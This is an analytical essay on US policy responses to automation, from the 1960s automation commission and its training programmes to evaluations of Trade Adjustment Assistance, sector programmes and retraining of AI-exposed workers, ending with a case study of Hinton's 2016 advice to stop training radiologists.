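Simple arithmetic supported the first answer. Unemployment rises unless output grows as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. For the decade ahead, the commission expected productivity to grow by about 2.8% a year, the labour force to grow by 1.9%, and hours to fall by perhaps 0.3 or 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment steady, and it had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long.

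The 1964 tax cut gave the commission something close to a test of whether the least educated had lost their jobs because employers no longer had any use for them. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If employers had no longer had any use for the least educated, extra spending should have done little for them. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, in which employers start with the applicants they like best and reach the back only when they need many workers. Education can move one person ahead of another in the queue without creating an additional job.

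The members published the points on which they disagreed. Reuther and four others complained that the report lacked urgency. Two company heads thought it gave technology too little credit. Thomas Watson of IBM took no part in any recommendation involving computers, because his company sold them.

### The pace of change

The commission measured the pace of change by output per hour of work in private business, which grew by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, growth rose less, from 2% to 2.5% a year. The members concluded that progress had sped up without a sharp break, and that one was unlikely in the next ten years.

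The commission also asked how long inventions take to reach the economy. In a study of 20 major innovations, the average time from basic discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years in the early 20th century to 14 years after 1945. In a second study, of 12 innovations, it took another one to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to copy a new technique. The commission inferred that most discoveries that would matter by 1975 must already be in development and identifiable. This was a sensible way to limit a forecast because it relied on slow adoption rather than on guesses about future inventions. But it works only while adoption stays slow, and the members admitted that they had too few cases to be conclusive.

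The commission's employment forecast was weaker. At its request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 88.7 million jobs in 1975, assuming that governments would keep demand high and unemployment at 3%. The commission's members were confident that governments would do so and did not examine a scenario in which governments failed. Unemployment averaged 8.5% in 1975, during the worst recession since the 1930s.

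### What the commission proposed

The commission's proposals to raise demand and create public jobs would reduce unemployment soon, while its education proposals would slowly make workers more adaptable. Its members said the country did not need to wait for education to solve unemployment.

| Proposal | Details | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public employment | 500,000 full-time jobs to begin with, at a cost of about $2 billion, for people who could not find other work | President Nixon vetoed a bill that included public jobs, then accepted 200,000 temporary ones in 1971 |
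| Income floor | Congress to study a minimum income allowance; existing schemes ranged from $2 billion to over $20 billion a year | Congress never passed a general floor, but in 1972 it created one for people who were old, blind or disabled |
| Free education | Two years of free public education after high school | No national system followed |
| Job matching | A national computer network listing vacancies and job seekers | Local job banks opened from the late 1960s and a national online one in 1995 |

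The public jobs scheme was the most adaptive of these. Officials would add jobs each year, or delay and cut back, depending on unemployment and experience with the scheme. The commission also wanted to expand the 1962 training programme, which it called "experimental in scale".

The commission firmly favoured general skills in schools. It wanted most pupils to study language, mathematics, science and history and put off vocational training until after high school, because a changing economy would reward versatility and employers could teach most job-specific skills at work. It also saw a drawback. Every improvement in schooling would leave older workers further behind, and about 30 million people in the labour force had no high school diploma.

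### How the training programme changed its purpose

The programme's staff first selected people with at least three years of work experience, because they believed automation was putting skilled workers out of jobs. Within a year, according to Ginzberg, researchers at the Department of Labor noticed that many applicants had little education or skill. This finding led the programme to begin shifting towards disadvantaged people before unemployment had fallen much.

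Falling unemployment then moved the programme further in the same direction, because as employers hired the experienced workers, the people still without jobs were increasingly those least likely to be hired. In the mid-1960s, Congress expanded the programme's provision for young people and set up separate schemes for them under its antipoverty law. The 1965 riots in Los Angeles and other cities made jobs for Black Americans a more urgent political question. Employers short of skilled workers also made demands on the programme, and a 1966 hearing of the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare considered amendments that added part-time training for occupations with shortages.

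By its tenth year, the programme also served people with much greater needs, including prisoners and returning Vietnam veterans, but it offered them the same short courses. The average trainee spent 22 weeks in a course, which Ginzberg thought was much too short to make them competitive even for an entry-level job. Living allowances took almost half the budget. In 1973, Congress replaced the act with a law that handed most decisions to local governments.

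### What the courses did for earnings

In February 1966, the commission judged that the courses had already paid for themselves. Eight months later, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) reported the first nationwide evaluation, which compared trainees with other people who had been unemployed at about the same time. The two groups were only roughly alike.

The economist Orley Ashenfelter used better data in *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings with Longitudinal Data* (1976) and a 1978 journal article. He matched the programme's records to the yearly earnings histories that the Social Security Administration keeps for pensions. He followed everyone who began a classroom course in the first three months of 1964 and compared them with a sample of other workers.

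Ashenfelter estimated that men earned between $150 and $500 a year more just after training than they otherwise would have. After five years, the gain had shrunk to perhaps half that. Women gained between $300 and $600 a year, with no clear decline. The men's gain may have shrunk because their skills became outdated or because untrained men caught up, and it is impossible to tell which from earnings records. Ashenfelter also warned that the trainees of 1964 were quite different from later ones, so his figures are weak evidence about the courses for disadvantaged people that came to dominate the programme.

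His other important finding was that trainees' earnings had dropped in the year before they enrolled. Losing a job is a common reason to sign up, but the drop makes the effect of training very hard to judge. Suppose a machinist earns $4,000 in 1962, loses the job and earns $2,500 in 1963, trains in 1964 and earns $4,500 in 1965. The earnings of similar workers who never trained rise by $100 each year. Measured from 1963, the machinist gains $2,000, of which $200 would have come anyway, so the course seems to be worth $1,800 a year. Measured from 1962, the gain is $500, of which $300 would have come anyway, so the course is worth $200 a year.

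The right answer depends on what would have happened without the course. It is $200 if the machinist would soon have found another job at the old wage, but may be closer to $1,800 if the trade had disappeared for good. An evaluator who chooses between them therefore takes a side in the automation debate, because a machine that eliminates an occupation causes a lasting loss, while a recession usually causes a temporary one.

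Evaluators who ignored the drop in trainees' earnings before training reported very large gains. One evaluation credited classroom courses with raising annual earnings by $1,180, or 84.8%, in the first year. Those figures imply that trainees had earned about $1,400 a year before, less than full-time work at the minimum wage would have paid, so the evaluation probably measured many of them at a low point. *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* later used an experiment in another training programme to estimate what participants would have earned without it, and found that the usual before-and-after methods failed.

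### Was the alarm mistaken?

On one reading, the automation scare was a false alarm. Unemployment fell below 4% within two years of the Triple Revolution memorandum, although technological change did not slow. The government's training programme survived because its courses were short and its managers could change whom they recruited. Its subsidies did not commit the government to any one forecast, so the government lost little when the predicted mass unemployment among skilled workers did not happen.

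On the other reading, the boom hid real losses. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining lost 46% of its jobs in the seven years to 1954. Unemployment among non-white workers was 9.8% in 1964, about twice the white rate. The commission projected that the non-white rate would be more than five times the national average by 1975 if non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation. Commentary's *Automation and the State* went further, arguing that economic growth of up to 6% a year had created no jobs for displaced, young and unskilled workers.

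That last claim looks too strong for the years after 1965, when the least educated gained most. But their gains depended on the boom. Employers hired many Black workers in the late 1960s and, as Ginzberg recalls, dismissed a significant share of them in the downturn of the early 1970s, because they laid off their most recent hires first.

The second reading is the better account of who was hurt. The public worried about computers and skilled factory workers, but mechanical cotton pickers and combine harvesters displaced the most workers. Many of those workers were Black southerners with little schooling, who moved to cities just as factories were cutting the jobs they could have done. When the programme turned to disadvantaged people in the cities, it probably reached more of the people machines had displaced than its founders had planned.

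The government corrected the programme's aim within a year but had no comparable way to correct the content of the training. Ashenfelter's journal article on the 1964 trainees appeared in 1978, five years after Congress replaced the act.

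## Retraining displaced workers in the United States

In 1962, Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act and also created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which was meant to retrain people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. TAA was based on the forecast that trade would shrink some industries while others kept hiring, so displaced workers would mainly need time and new skills. It accepted new workers until 2022. Economists have studied TAA and later programmes with much better data than Ashenfelter had in the 1970s.

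### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Workers applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance as a group. They, their union, their employer or a state agency petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). Workers replaced by machines did not qualify unless trade had also contributed to their layoffs.

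Members of an approved group could get a subsidy to train for a new occupation. Once their unemployment benefit ran out, they could also collect a weekly payment of the same amount while they trained. The benefit and the weekly payment together could last 130 weeks, compared with the 22 weeks that the average trainee spent on a course under the 1962 training act. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead claim wage insurance, which covered half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 a year would receive $4,000 a year.

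In 2021, 51% of participants in the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program received training and 11% collected wage insurance. Training cost an average of $13,000 per person and income support another $23,000, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025).

Congress last renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 2015 and set an expiry date. From July 2021 the programme accepted only production workers, and from 1 July 2022 it accepted no new workers. The House of Representatives twice passed bills that would have extended it, but the extension never became law. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering about 192,000 workers were waiting, and the U.S. Department of Labor had no authority to investigate them. In September 2026 the department was still notifying workers that it could not accept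 new petitions.

Annual funding for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) fell from $790 million in 2017 to $29 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Some funding remains because workers whom the department approved before the program closed to new workers keep a lifetime right to training, so states have to keep TAA running even in years when nobody uses it. Congress had set the closing date seven years in advance, and the date did not depend on the number of layoffs or the evidence on results.

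### Two evaluations with opposite results

Officials couldn't refuse Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to eligible workers, so researchers couldn't run a randomised trial. Instead, in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) used data from 26 states to compare TAA participants with people who claimed unemployment insurance after losing manufacturing jobs at about the same time, mostly in 2005 and 2006. They estimated each person's probability of being a TAA participant from characteristics such as past earnings, then matched participants to claimants with similar probabilities.

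TAA participants were less likely than the matched claimants to have a job during the first three years, and caught up only in the fourth. The evaluators calculated that the programme left society about $54,000 worse off per participant, and that participants themselves bore half of the loss. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used the evaluation to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

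According to a synthesis for the U.S. Department of Labor (2013), younger participants and those who took the training were more likely to have caught up by the fourth year. Older participants and those who took the income support without the training were still behind.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that the department assigned TAA petitions to investigators almost at random, and that some investigators approved more of them than others. Similar workers could therefore get TAA or miss out depending on who handled their case.

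In an invented example, investigators A and B each handle petitions covering 1,000 similar workers. A approves 80% of the workers and B approves 60%, and A's workers later earn an average of $1,000 a year more than B's, or $1 million in total. If approval is the only difference between the groups, the whole gap comes from the 200 extra workers A approved, so the estimated effect of approval is $5,000 a year for each of them.

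Hyman applied this idea to records of 300,000 workers. Over ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more than they would have without TAA, even though they gave up earnings while they trained. They were more likely to be working and earned more when they worked, and in the hardest-hit regions they were more likely to change industry or move away. However, the yearly gain shrank over time and disappeared after about ten years.

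### Why the two designs disagree

The studies differ most in which workers they compared. Laid-off workers who find a good job within a month have no reason to sign up for TAA, so participants are disproportionately people who were struggling. Matching can account for age and past earnings, but not for a promising job interview. Hyman avoided this problem by comparing workers in approved groups with workers in rejected groups, whether or not they enrolled.

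The Mathematica team knew about the problem and added a second comparison group of only people who had used up their unemployment benefits. Comparing trainees with that group probably biases the estimate in the other direction, because it leaves out everyone who found work quickly. TAA trainees were about as likely to be employed in the fourth year as the full group of claimants, and 11.3 percentage points more likely to be employed in the final quarter than the people who had used up their benefits.

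The two studies also covered different periods. People who lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006 and trained for two years returned to the job market around the 2008 recession, and the evaluation stopped after four years. Hyman followed workers for ten years and drew on 20 years of data. A programme that lowers earnings at first and raises them later will look worse in the shorter study.

Hyman's design handles self-selection better, so it deserves more weight on whether retraining can work. But it measures the effect on borderline groups, whose approval depended on how strict their investigator was. Workers in clear-cut cases may have gained more or less. The Mathematica evaluation is still a useful warning about the first three years, when trainees have the least income.

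Although the gains faded, ten years of higher earnings can justify a course. It is unclear why the gains faded, as it was for the men in Ashenfelter's study.

### A randomised trial of training vouchers

Most Americans who lost a job never qualified for TAA. From 1998 they could use programmes under the Workforce Investment Act, which Congress replaced in 2014 with the similar Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). One programme mainly serves poor adults, and another serves dislocated workers, who have usually lost a stable job. Jacobs and Canedy (2026) report in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* that about 500,000 people a year use the two programmes and about 200,000 of them receive a training voucher. The vouchers cost $500 million a year, or $2,500 each, less than a fifth of what TAA spent on training one person. Voucher holders choose from more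 than 75,000 courses without comparable data on the courses' results.

The Department of Labor tested the two programmes in a randomised trial. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reported the results after 30 months for about 36,000 people in 28 randomly chosen local areas. Staff randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second also got help from staff with job search and placement, and the third could get all of that plus a training voucher, if eligible.

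People who got help from staff earned more than those who got only basic services. Adding the offer of a training voucher had no measurable effect on earnings within 30 months. But many people who weren't offered vouchers paid for courses in other ways, such as with federal student grants, so the groups differed only somewhat in how much training they received. If the offer of a voucher raised the share of people who train from 30% to 40%, and training raised earnings by $2,000 a year, average earnings would differ between the groups by only $200 a year. That difference is easy to miss among people whose earnings vary by many thousands of dollars.

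Fortson and colleagues add that a stronger economy or larger budgets might have changed the findings. Still, this is the largest randomised test of general-purpose retraining in the United States, and it provides little support for giving displaced workers a small voucher and a long list of courses.

### Programmes built around one industry

Sector programmes have done much better. They choose an industry with unfilled, reasonably paid jobs, find out what its employers want, and train people for those jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four randomised trials with about 6,800 participants in total.

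| Trial | People | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | 1,286 | Health care, office work, IT, construction and manufacturing, in Boston, New York and Milwaukee |
| Project QUEST | 410 | Health care, in San Antonio |
| Year Up | 2,544 | IT and finance, for people aged 18 to 24: six months of classes, then a six-month internship |
| WorkAdvance | 2,564 | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport and environmental clean-up, in Tulsa, New York and northeast Ohio |

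After training, participants earned 12% to 34% more than people who were not selected in the lottery. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs in better-paid industries, and less from higher employment. The gains lasted, and *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that some effects grew after the second year.

Three features seem to matter. First, the programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so employers learn to trust their graduates. Second, they work closely with employers, who advise on course content and sometimes provide internships. Third, they teach skills that many firms in an industry recognise, usually with a certificate. Katz and colleagues argue that firms provide too little of this training themselves because a worker with a recognised certificate can leave for a competitor. Most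 programmes also teach workplace behaviour and help with problems such as childcare or transport.

The trials tested these features as a package, so they can't show how much each one contributes. The lottery took place after screening, which makes the comparison fair, but the gains were measured only among people who passed the screening. A laid-off 58-year-old with weak reading skills might not have passed.

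Results also differed between providers using the same model. In WorkAdvance, Per Scholas trained New Yorkers for IT support jobs and achieved by far the largest gains, while another New York provider achieved little or nothing. The best programmes also cost much more than a voucher. Year Up spent about $28,000 per person. A government copying Per Scholas for 100,000 people would have to find staff, employers and vacancies on a scale that no trial has tested.

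### Workers whose jobs AI could do

The main study of retraining for workers whose jobs are exposed to AI is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It started from 1.6 million spells of training between 2012 and 2023, but most records did not list an occupation, which left about 108,000. The researchers matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help, left the programme in the same year, and come from an occupation that AI could do to a similar degree.

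Trainees from the half of occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with, or roughly 14% more. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Exposed workers who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29% less than the average gain for exposed trainees.

The 29% penalty means that people gained less by training for jobs AI could take over. It doesn't show that learning to use AI pays badly. Hyman and colleagues call highly exposed jobs "AI-intensive", but their exposure scores measure how many of a job's tasks AI could do, whether or not the worker uses AI. Former cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives are common in the most exposed group.

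Hyman and colleagues also call training for occupations less exposed to AI "general", although they know only which occupation each trainee was aiming for. A plastering course would count as general because AI can do little of a plasterer's work, but it teaches job-specific skills. The study therefore can't show whether adults should learn general or job-specific skills.

Other limits make the gains less certain. The researchers followed people for only three quarters after training, and gains from TAA took years to fade. Caseworkers decide who gets training and may favour applicants who seem likely to succeed. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of the trainees were displaced workers from the lower part of the income distribution, so the results don't mean everyone should enrol in training.

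Most of the gains came from the latest years in the data, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that employers then considered applicants they would otherwise have passed over, and that a course helped trainees stand out in this group. However, an older review of more than 200 evaluations, which they cite, found some evidence that training works better when jobs are scarce, so it is unsettled whether worker shortages make training more effective.

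In a revised version of the paper that covers the years to 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimate that the return to retraining for workers from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and less to new courses in skills that complement AI. Labour was also scarce in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the shortage and how much from the moves. Gains caused by the shortage would disappear in a recession, whereas gains from moving should last as long as the less exposed occupations have room for more workers.

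The researchers also rank occupations by an "AI Retrainability Index". For each move between occupations, they multiply the change in AI exposure by the gain in earnings, rescaled from 0 to 1, and compare the result with the matched person's. An occupation scores well only if its displaced workers move into more exposed jobs. Workers who earn much more by moving to less exposed jobs lower the score. Legal occupations, mostly paralegals, rank first. The data largely predate AI that can do much of a paralegal's work, so the ranking is a poor guide to who should move into more AI-exposed work now.

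Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the same programmes. In more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023, 45% of participants with adequate data returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. Jacobs and Canedy scored each person from −1 to 1, based equally on the change in wages and whether the new job involved fewer routine tasks. The median score was 0.01, almost no change. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes did best, but apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24.

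The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jacobs and Canedy cover everyone in the system, only about 5% of whom received any training, while Hyman and colleagues study trainees. Jacobs and Canedy also have no comparison group. They warn that wages may have recovered without any help, a problem Ashenfelter found in the 1960s data, and that employers choose their apprentices, who might have done well anyway. Their measure of routine work captures an earlier wave of automation, so someone who moved from a warehouse to an office might count as a success while becoming more exposed to AI.

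### Injured workers in Denmark

The most encouraging evidence comes from longer and more expensive training. Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025), in *Changing Tracks*, studied Danes who had worked steadily until a physical injury at work limited what they could earn. Some enrolled in bachelor's degrees that built on their vocational training. For example, an injured carpenter might study how to plan and supervise building projects.

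In Denmark, some vocational qualifications give access to related degrees and others don't. Humlum and colleagues compared injured workers with and without such access. Those who took a degree because they had access moved from disability benefits into full-time jobs and earned 25% more than before their injury. The researchers estimate that the public subsidy paid for itself four times over.

This is strong evidence that manual workers can succeed at university in mid-career. But the injury took away the carpenter's physical ability without reducing demand for building work, so the carpenter's knowledge of construction kept its value. A paralegal displaced by AI could still do the work, but their knowledge may lose its value, and many related office jobs are exposed too. Anyone who began a degree in 2027 would also graduate after the date by which Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably have overtaken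 every human expert.

### When fewer occupations are hiring

Every successful programme here moved people into occupations that were still hiring. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) found that unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college earned about 6% more three to four years later than similar people who did not. The gains came largely from those who changed industry, especially to health care.

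Trials measure what happens to trainees, but can miss what happens to other applicants. Suppose a city has 100 vacancies for IT support staff and 300 qualified applicants. A programme trains 50 more people, and 30 of them get jobs. A trial could measure a gain of up to 30 jobs, but the city still fills only 100 vacancies, and 30 other applicants have missed out. If the city had only 60 qualified applicants, the same programme would have filled 30 vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty. Large training programmes therefore do the most good when employers can't find enough qualified people.

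In the slow scenario for accounting, and probably in the medium one, displaced accountants could still find employers with vacancies. Sector programmes are then a good use of public money, and they are short enough to adjust as vacancies change. In the fast scenario, whether retraining would work depends on how much other work AI takes over at the same time. If AI takes over most office work, health care and skilled manual trades may go on hiring for a while, but they would have to absorb people from many occupations at once. The jobs on offer may also be poor. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants in the current programmes end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant, with little prospect of advancement.

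Evaluations are also too slow to guide policy during rapid automation. The Mathematica report appeared six years after most of the job losses it studied, and the voucher trial's results came out three years after Congress replaced the act. Governments that expand retraining in that scenario would need to watch simpler indicators, such as trainees' job offers and the number of vacancies in each target occupation.

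Some alternatives to retraining require less knowledge of which occupations will survive. One is wage insurance, which supports people in whatever job they find but does not help those who find none. Jacobs and Canedy point to evidence that the wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) raised employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run.

In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would also help that group. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also includes "transition wages" for people who retrain. Payments triggered by the 8.5% threshold would not need a new vote, and officials would not have to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff. Under TAA, such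 judgements varied so much between investigators that Hyman could treat them as a lottery.

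## The 2016 advice to stop training radiologists

Retraining programmes help people after their jobs have gone. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, proposed acting years earlier, telling an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. According to the transcript in *Is the Singularity Near?*, Hinton thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and added that "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

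The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, separates the forecast from the advice. The forecast, that AI would read images better than people, was about Hinton's own field. The advice also depended on many other things, including what radiologists do all day, whether regulators and insurers would let hospitals manage without them, and how many scans doctors would order once reading became cheaper.

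The timing of the advice made some sense because radiologists train for so long. An American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in a radiology residency (paid hospital training) and one or two in a subspecialty, according to an essay by a radiology resident in The New Republic (2024). A student who won a residency place in March 2017 would have started independent practice around 2023 with a whole career ahead, and AI might already have overtaken radiologists by then.

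### What happened to the profession

American hospitals kept training radiologists. Each March the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) runs the Match, which assigns medical students to residencies. In the table below, the 2016 residency places come from NRMP's *Results and Data 2016 Main Residency Match* (2016), and the 2026 places come from the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026). The number of radiologists comes from a Yale study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The pay figures are from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and the caseload figure is from *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

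| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residency places, diagnostic and interventional | 1,183 (2016) | 1,513 (2026) | NRMP; AuntMinnie |
| Share of diagnostic places filled | 95% (2016) | 98% (2026) | NRMP; AuntMinnie |
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | AuntMinnie |
| Average pay | about $350,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) | Mousa |
| Imaging caseload | 100 (2018) | 125 (early 2025) | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

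Most of the new places are in interventional radiology, whose doctors use scans to guide needles and catheters. Separate residencies for it barely existed in 2016, and they partly replaced training that used to follow a diagnostic residency, so diagnostic and interventional places should be counted together.

The workforce has grown more slowly than the number of training places. The Yale researchers found 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 Americans in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that the share of radiologists who quit each year also rose, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

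Consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade in which pay rose 48%, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. The recruitment platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open job adverts in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The total would mean one vacancy for every five radiologists, so the platform probably counts some jobs more than once. But pay, vacancies and caseloads all point to a shortage, and Hinton's remark about having plenty of radiologists has proved less accurate than the forecast about AI.

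The advice may have influenced students more than hospitals. The resident in The New Republic knew a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Figures from the Association of Program Directors in Radiology imply that applicants fell from about 2,000 in 2018 to 1,800 in 2020, then rose to about 2,350 in 2023. Fears about AI that later faded could explain this pattern, but the figures don't establish the cause. Radiology was already unpopular in 2015, before the advice, when nearly 14% of the main group of diagnostic places went unfilled.

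### Why AI did not remove the jobs

The best-supported explanation is that AI performed worse in hospitals than in tests. Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data. Of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

Some of the evidence from everyday practice concerns older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancers. This is strong evidence that software's good test results can mislead about how well it works in practice, but this software was far weaker than today's AI.

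Most radiology models also perform only one task on one type of scan, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every alert.

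Rules on payment and liability also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration requires much more evidence for software that works without a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover it, one of them through a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". These rules are well documented, but nobody has measured how many jobs they saved. Few models could have read whole scans unaided anyway, so the rules will matter more as AI improves. Governments could also change the rules in less time than it takes to train a radiologist.

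Besides reading images, radiologists supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The study was small, and many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so the figure may be too low for the profession as a whole.

If radiologists spend 36% of their time reading images, AI taking over all of that reading would have cut the radiologist time needed per scan to 64% of what it was. The number of scans would then have had to rise by 56% to keep every job, but caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A fifth of the work would have disappeared (1.25 × 0.64 = 0.8). Radiologists' other tasks and rising demand therefore can't explain why the jobs survived unless AI also did much less of the reading than Hinton expected.

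There is good evidence that demand grew but only weak evidence that AI caused the growth. The main precedent is the move from film to digital images, which raised radiologists' productivity on CT scans by 98% within a year at Vancouver General Hospital. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists were laid off. But scanners also improved in those years. More recently, an ageing population and wider insurance cover would have raised demand even without AI.

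### If training had stopped

If American hospitals had stopped taking radiology residents starting with the March 2017 Match, the first after Hinton spoke, people already in training would have kept qualifying and the first gap would have appeared in 2023. By the end of 2026, four years' worth of new radiologists would be missing, or about 4,400 people, equal to more than a tenth of the 2022 workforce. Hospitals would also have lost their residents, who numbered 5,630 in 2024 and do part of the daily work.

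The next table shows what would have happened if hospitals had changed their minds. It assumes six years from the Match to independent practice and uses the number of diagnostic places filled each year, assumed to be 1,100 for 2017. It does not account for dropouts or include the smaller number of interventional residents.

| First Match after the stop | Radiologists never trained | First new radiologists start work |
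|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,500 | 2028 |
| 2027 | about 11,500 | 2033 |

If hospitals had restarted training in 2022, just after Hinton's first deadline, they would still have gone five years without new radiologists. If they had waited until 2027, the gap would have lasted ten years, and with 2.5% of radiologists leaving each year, the workforce would have shrunk from 38,306 in 2022 to about 29,700 in 2032.

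Recovery would have taken longer than the gap. If hospitals restarted training in 2027 with 50% more places than they offer now, they would train roughly 620 extra radiologists a year, and replacing the missing 11,500 would take between 18 and 19 years. That puts full recovery around 2051, or in the late 2040s if some of the missing radiologists would have left anyway. Even these dates are optimistic, because diagnostic places grew by only 12% between 2018 and 2025, and hospitals short of radiologists would also be short of people to teach new ones.

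The opposite mistake, training too many radiologists, would have done less harm. If AI had replaced radiologists by 2026, about 11,500 people would have spent up to six years on training or work that was no longer needed. That would have been a serious loss, but they would still have been doctors, and their medical degrees and general year would have counted towards another specialty.

The decision is also revisited every year. Someone who half believed Hinton in 2016 could have held the number of training places steady and reconsidered each March, at the risk of training about 1,100 unneeded specialists for each year of delay. No single American body could have ordered a complete stop, but ministers in England could have, because the government there controls the number of training places.

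### Early, or wrong in kind?

Hinton has since revised the timing of his prediction more than its direction. In 2023 he expected AI to match radiologists in another 10 to 15 years. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he said his 2016 remark had been too broad and had concerned only image analysis, and that he now expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had underestimated the time needed by a factor of about three, which would move his original five-year prediction from 2021 to 2031. A doctor who won a residency place in March 2026 will start independent practice around 2032.

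Some of the obstacles of the past decade are weakening. In September 2026 *Science* published a general-purpose imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). Such a model removes the need for a separate tool for each question. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that in June the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to software that drafts chest X-ray reports. This status speeds up review but does not permit sale. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) covers new "AI-native" practices, which claim to make radiologists more efficient and sometimes to improve diagnosis.

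Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him and argues against the idea on patient safety grounds. Katz has a budget to balance, so his judgement is not neutral.

Evidence from the past decade can't show whether Hinton was early or wrong about how automation affects jobs, because almost no hospital let AI read scans without a doctor. The evidence mostly reflects how quickly hospitals adopt AI. If AI comes to read most scans alone and the number of radiologists then falls, Hinton was early. If the number doesn't fall, because radiologists move to other work or doctors order many more scans, his mistake was to assume that automating the reading of scans would reduce the need for radiologists.

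Planners could watch for trials in ordinary hospitals, on unselected patients, in which AI working alone misses no more than radiologists do. A decision by Medicare to pay for scans that no doctor has read would matter even more. The best guide to how many radiologists to train is whether scans per radiologist are rising faster than the total number of scans. If they are, hospitals need fewer radiologists, however well AI does in tests.

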